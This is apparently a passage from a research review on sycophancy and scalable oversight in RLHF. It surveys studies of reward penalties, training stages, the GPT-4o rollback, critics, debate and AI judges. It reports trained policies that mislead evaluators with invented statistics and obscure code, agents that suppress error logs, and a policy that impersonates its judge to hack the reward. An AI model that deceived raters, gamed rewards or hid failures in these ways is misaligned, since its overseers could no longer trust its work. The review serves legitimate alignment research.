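Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

c = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}.

In the worked case this is 0.5 at any pressure, which cancels the agreeing responses' advantage but only holds their share at 30%, where it was before training. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting policy.

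The proof assumes that developers can tell which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. If they could do this reliably, they would already have the outside knowledge that is missing from the rater labels. Any real detector makes errors, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit those errors, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective framing.

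Shapira and colleagues leave tests of their penalty to future work but point to an earlier experiment. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman studied how a model's comments on a poem change when the user claims to like or dislike it. They say that both RLHF and best-of-n make this kind of sycophancy worse. According to Shapira and colleagues, subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

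### How much comes from the ratings

A model may already be sycophantic before it is trained on raters' preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and flatters users who ask for personal advice. After training on example answers but before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

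Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role. Shapira and colleagues' theorem suggests one reason the increases were small. On the opinion benchmark, one model already agreed with users 91.8% of the time before preference training, so there was little disagreement left to remove. Ratings might also have contributed indirectly. Developers often take example answers from existing models, and if raters' choices shaped those models, a new model could learn their sycophancy from the examples before preference training.

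The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's suggestion of a wrong answer, every model could be swayed even before post-training, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. When the user objected to a correct answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," models that had only been pretrained largely kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave way more often than the model it came from.

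Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models often abandoned correct answers. The difference may be due to their test, which used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, including justifications and citations. A model that changes its answer after reading a citation is responding partly to apparent evidence, which a bare objection doesn't provide.

Optimizing against a single reward model can also increase some kinds of sycophancy while reducing others. Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made a policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages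 had contributed, but a reward that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it.

### Certainty and model size

The factor p(1 − p) in Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests that scale could help. If the starting policy almost always gives the correct answer, whatever the user says, p is close to zero and there is almost nothing to amplify. A larger model answers more questions correctly, so its p should be close to zero more often.

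How certain it must be depends on the pressure. The table keeps the reward advantage for agreement at 0.5.

| Starting share of agreeing responses | At pressure 4 | At pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.5% |

If a policy repeats the raters' error in one of every hundred responses, mild optimization for their approval is safe, but strong optimization can make the error common. Greater certainty in the right answer delays this but doesn't remove the cause, which is the raters' preference for the wrong answer.

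A model's certainty about an answer helps only if the model keeps that answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues measured how certain each model was of its answer before anyone challenged it. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they were more certain of about as often as those they were less certain of. All of these models were small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

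Early studies linked sycophancy to larger models. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor eliminated this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with size in Google's PaLM models and that instruction tuning increased it further. But a replication on OpenAI's pretrained models the same year found little or no sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues still say that sycophancy tends to rise with scale, citing this early work.

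In most measurements from 2026, by contrast, larger models were less sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models gave in to users' wrong opinions less often and held on to correct answers more often, but when they did abandon a correct answer, they tended to be more confident in the wrong one. On medical questions, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy clearly declined with size across Qwen 3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The trend was weaker for Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions were more sycophantic than Qwen 3 models of similar size.

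*SyPS* (2026) measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to these cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another, so size alone is a poor predictor of sensitivity.

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found the reverse trend on hard arithmetic problems with a wrong hint. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint on these problems but followed it 24% to 32% of the time on easier ones, while stronger models were more sycophantic on the hard ones. The paper suggests that justifying a wrong hint takes skill, much as extracting hidden tests does, but its evidence is thin. In the eight failures it traced, the model worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hinted answer anyway, which looks more like obedience than skilled justification.

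None of these comparisons used models of different sizes trained on the same ratings. They suggest that larger models are better at resisting wrong suggestions on questions with a known answer, but they do not show that scale would help where raters cannot recognise the right answer.

### Learning to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure the approval gap directly.

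For question answering, a policy based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter code model wrote solutions to competition problems. The reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

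The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. For each task, they judged the answers that the policies before and after RLHF gave to 250 questions, without knowing which policy had written each answer. The last column of the table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that both policies got wrong.

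| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, the policies gained approval while correctness barely changed, so the approval gap widened. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. That reward came from people who had as much time as they wanted, so giving raters more time during training did not prevent the effect.

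Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Reduced effort does not seem to explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly more time on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Reinforcement learning itself was not the cause, because policies trained on true correctness became more correct and misled people far less often.

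To convince evaluators in question answering, the trained policies invented statistics, selected favourable passages and argued for wrong answers more consistently than the earlier policy, which had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained policies' programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and the wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

These findings also suggest that raters who are calibrated on the starting policy's answers may not be calibrated on answers that training has selected for being convincing. Before training with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers. A developer who used that figure to correct ratings after training would have been off by 24 percentage points. Evaluators also accepted wrong arguments with complete confidence more often after training, though Wen and colleagues caution that their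 payment scheme discouraged people from admitting uncertainty.

The experiments used small models, tight time limits and only two kinds of task, and they did not compare evaluators of different ability. More skilled evaluators might be harder to mislead, though they might also face more capable models that argue better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI's advantage came from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length.

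These experiments give a reason to doubt that raters can resist persuasion by a skilled model, especially raters who have three minutes to check a long, detailed argument. The experts in the experiments did the persuading, so the results do not show that experts are easy to persuade. The results also do not show that people accepted false claims.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can also be wrong because they lack evidence, without being persuaded. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses agents whose raters see only part of what happened. In its examples, an agent carries out tasks in a user's terminal and the rater sees only a log of the output. RLHF then rewards the agent for how successful it looks in the log.

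Suppose an agent can attempt an installation that succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure −3, so an attempt is worth −1 on average. Declining, with a note in the log, is worth 0, so it is the better choice. But the agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves an empty log. If the rater believes that an empty log hides a failure with probability h and is otherwise harmless, the rater values it at −3h. Attempting the installation with errors suppressed then gets an average rating of (1 − 3h)/2, which is higher than the rating for declining whenever h is below one third. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", because the agent gets a higher rating by making the rater overestimate its work.

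A suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose a success with a quiet log is worth 1, a success with a detailed log is worth 0.8 because the user dislikes the clutter, and a failure is worth 0. A rater who thinks a quiet log means success only 70% of the time values it at 0.7, so training favours the detailed log. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" because the agent does worse work to show the rater that it succeeded.

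A more accurate reward model would not correct either mistake. Better calibration would help, because a rater who knew how often empty logs hide failures would set h correctly. But that rate changes as the policy learns to suppress errors, so the rater would have to keep re-estimating it from cases where someone had checked the terminal directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

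The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward.

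Memory may have contributed too, though OpenAI had no evidence that it broadly increases sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. This effect arises when people use the model, so better ratings of ordinary conversations might not reveal it.

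OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, including its automated evaluations and a test in which a small group of users seemed to like the new version. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The user test measured approval, much as the added reward did, so it could not show that approval no longer matched what OpenAI wanted.

Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to go with the positive results from users over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

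After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its user experiments and let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good. Under that rule, the expert testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

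## Raters helped by experts, AI critics and debate

Developers can try to extend the part of quality that raters judge, which the argument that training favours what is measured treats as fixed. They can give raters more expertise, more time and help from AI systems, and that help can improve along with the model being judged. The evaluators misled in Wen and colleagues' study worked alone and under time pressure. If assisted raters could recognise every quality that matters, the approval gap would close.

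### Checking and producing

The reply depends on the premise that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. For example, someone who could never find the error in a large spreadsheet can still confirm it once told to look at a hidden row. Leike and colleagues propose to apply this recursively. A user trains a model on tasks simple enough to check, then uses that model to help evaluate harder tasks. A model trained on those tasks then helps the user evaluate even harder ones.

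They acknowledge that evaluating an answer isn't always easier than producing one, since checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to write. However, training for approval also rewards explanations that are convincing but wrong.

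The premise is also weaker than what RLHF needs, because checking an answer may be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the rater, especially when the policy is more capable than the rater. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) offers some encouragement, since it found that evaluators trained on easier problems remained useful for improving answers to harder ones. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which used AI judges to look for shortcuts in solutions to science problems, found that judges missed shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. Checking each step did not make up for being unable to solve the problem, because a numerical search can contain no wrong step and still avoid the analysis that the problem was meant to test.

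### Experts and written critiques

Using expert raters is the most direct form of help, but it is expensive, and experts still miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT to review code written by the model. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per example. At that pace, reviewing both answers in 10,000 comparisons would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. The contractors still caught far fewer bugs than AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular software libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs.

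The best of these critics, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that the team trained with RLHF to write comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings served as the preference data. Unlike raters in ordinary preference labeling, the contractors knew about at least one real bug in each altered answer, so they could tell whether a critique had found it.

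Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% for inserted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, training a model as a critic reduced missed bugs about as much as a 30-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, which exposed part of an approval gap in that data.

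The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more false alarms as well as more real bugs. Contractors who were given CriticGPT's comments as a first draft caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered its findings. Filtering does little to catch bugs that the model misses.

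A critic's false alarms matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of faulty answers and 20% of correct ones. If one answer in ten is faulty, 31% of its objections are justified. If a better policy gets only one answer in fifty wrong, the figure falls to 7.5%. A rater who trusts every objection would then mostly penalize correct answers, so the rater has to be able to check the objections.

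### Debate before a judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge picks the winner. If one debater presents a 100-step proof and the other disputes step 37, the judge can concentrate on that step, and the debaters can split it into smaller ones if it is still too hard. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) recounts that Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play would let a judge with limited computing time settle problems far too hard to check directly. But a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into parts so that finding the flaw is harder than judging the original claim.

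Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In several of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage Khan and colleagues found in 2024 shrank when the judge could see the text, so part of it came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, gave judges the whole problem in mathematics, coding and logic, and found weak effects or none.

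Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

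| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most for training, because it rewards the policy for being wrong. The critics in these pairs were clearly better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tested the critics' objections. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges tended to summarize the objections without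 checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that developers could test whether a critic is more accurate than the judge before relying on it.

Debate can help people as well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

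The gain is real but modest. Guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the 16-point rise could have come from weakening people's confidence in false beliefs without teaching them anything. The consultancy group had less room for this kind of gain because it started slightly above 50%. When researchers asked people about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues present this as evidence that the benefit extends to related claims, but the rise was not statistically significant. Combining several people's judgments by weighted vote gave the best result, an increase from 45.8% to 65.3%.

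Debate does not remove the incentive to persuade. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which techniques such as jargon, padding and fallacies shifted verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues had selected debates in which the techniques swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may not apply to ordinary debates. But training a policy to win debates would also select for whatever sways its judge.

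A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. With the weakest judge, this did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method also doesn't help when both models make the same mistake, because they then have no disagreement to resolve.

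### Shared mistakes and the capability gap

Models often make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much the errors of different language models overlap, after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. A developer who replaces both the policy and its judge with better models may therefore have fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors could be ones the judge also makes.

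Adding judges does not help much in that case. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three 89.61%. Three judges as accurate as the best one would reach 97% by majority vote if their errors were independent. The jury gained almost none of that improvement because its members mostly failed on the same answers.

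In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate also gave less consistent results with AI judges than with people. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not quite by a statistically significant amount. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, minorities gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The reverse happened in diverse panels, which suggests that variety among judges matters more than their number.

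Whether oversight can keep pace with capability also depends on how large the gap between judge and policy becomes. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models gave answers that were harder to criticize but were also better critics. A developer benefits from scale only if the improvement in criticism outweighs the added difficulty and the judge can still check what the critics say.

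In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the success of oversight depends on the gap in strength between a weaker overseer and the stronger system it oversees. They treated oversight as a contest and gave each side a score on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict who will win. A player with a 400-point lead normally wins about ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

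With a gap of 400 points in general capability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. The chances fell further for stronger systems. These estimates come from a model fitted to four games, so the exact figures may not transfer to RLHF, but they count against the idea that a chain of AI assistants automatically preserves the quality of human judgment.

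### Fewer errors, or better hidden ones

Assistance can reduce the number of errors that raters miss while the reward still favors the remaining ones. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, 30% contain an error that a critic can expose, and 10% contain an error that the critic misses too. Right answers receive a reward of 1. Answers with errors that raters miss receive 1.1, because they are slightly more polished, and those with errors that raters catch receive 0.1. Without the critic, raters miss both kinds of error. Pressure is again one divided by the weight of the KL penalty, and the best policy under that penalty gives the following shares of wrong answers.

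| Raters | Before training | At pressure 5 | At pressure 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 40% | 52% | 83% |
| With the critic | 40% | 22% | 55% |

The critic helps at both levels of pressure. It almost eliminates the errors it can expose, but as pressure increases, the share of answers with hidden errors rises from 10% to 21% and then to 55%. Above a pressure of about 14, the policy makes more errors than it did before training, even with the critic's help.

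If the hidden errors receive a reward of 0.9 instead of 1.1, the share of wrong answers falls to 10% at pressure 5 and 2% at pressure 20. The critic misses the same errors in both cases, so a test of how many errors assisted raters catch in the starting policy's answers would not distinguish them. The outcome depends on whether the errors that remain hidden receive more reward than correct answers. Assistance leaves less of quality unmeasured, but optimization can concentrate the policy's failures in the part that remains unmeasured.

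### Training against an assisted judge

The results above from McAleese, Elasky, Carro, Liu and their colleagues show how well people or models judge a fixed set of outputs. To find out whether assistance still helps under optimization, researchers have to train a policy on the assisted judge's verdicts, or at least use those verdicts to select the policy's answers.

In an early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to argue about stories hidden from the judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, but not under consultancy. But the debaters learned to argue for an assigned answer, so the experiment does not show whether training improves the answers a policy chooses for itself.

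Arcadia Alignment (2026), a research group, addressed that question with best-of-n sampling, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the solutions and weaker models to judge them. On some programming and formal proof tasks, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, which is overoptimization against the judge. Adding a critic reduced the problem, but optimizing the critic as well brought no clear further gain. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main experiment covered only 28 questions. Choosing the best of 20 solutions also corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2 nats, so the experiment does not show what happens after long training.

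Kenton's team later ran a much stronger test of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human raters with a model. The team trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge never saw, so they could measure how far the judge's approval departed from correctness.

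In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, the judge assessed it eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favour. In debate, the same policy also played a critic who attacked the solution before the judge decided. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r, and training improved both roles at once.

The baseline policy soon learned to deceive the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness about as closely as before, and the policy's accuracy did not collapse.

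| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the truth. How well accuracy holds up under further training matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who cannot measure the true objective do not know when to stop.

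This success depended on limiting the length of the critiques. Without a word limit, they kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

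The judge became easier to exploit when the researchers weakened it by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the policy of misreading the problem. Adding a round in which the policy could reply brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic, although the extra round had not helped the normal judge. A developer may therefore be able to compensate for a weaker judge with more debate, at least over the range tested.

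Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one, as in RLHF comparisons, led to faster exploitation than having it judge one at a time. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy and eventually made the decline worse. A change that should make checking easier can thus make a reward worse, as the keyword check for visual evidence did in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

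Cutting the training set to a fifth of the problems hurt generalization much more when the reward came from correct answers than when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. That would help explain why policies learn to exploit judges so readily. With best-of-n sampling, the policy cannot learn a trick on one problem and apply it to others, which may be why Arcadia Alignment's fixed critics worked well while fixed critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments did no better than the baseline.

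Guan and Hou had less success with a more elaborate form of debate designed to deal with hidden flaws. One model broke a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gave the probability that each part was true. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But their models had only 1 billion parameters, so lack of ability could also explain it.

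None of these experiments used verdicts from human raters helped by critics or debate to train a policy to answer questions. The judges were models, and in Kenton and colleagues' study the judge came from the same family as the policy. Every problem had a known answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on tasks where correctness is ambiguous, and developers most need assisted raters for those tasks.

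Even in mathematics, the reward did not capture everything the critic could detect. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic directly on correct labels, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. A more capable critic can extend what ratings measure only to cases where the judge can recognise that the critic is right.
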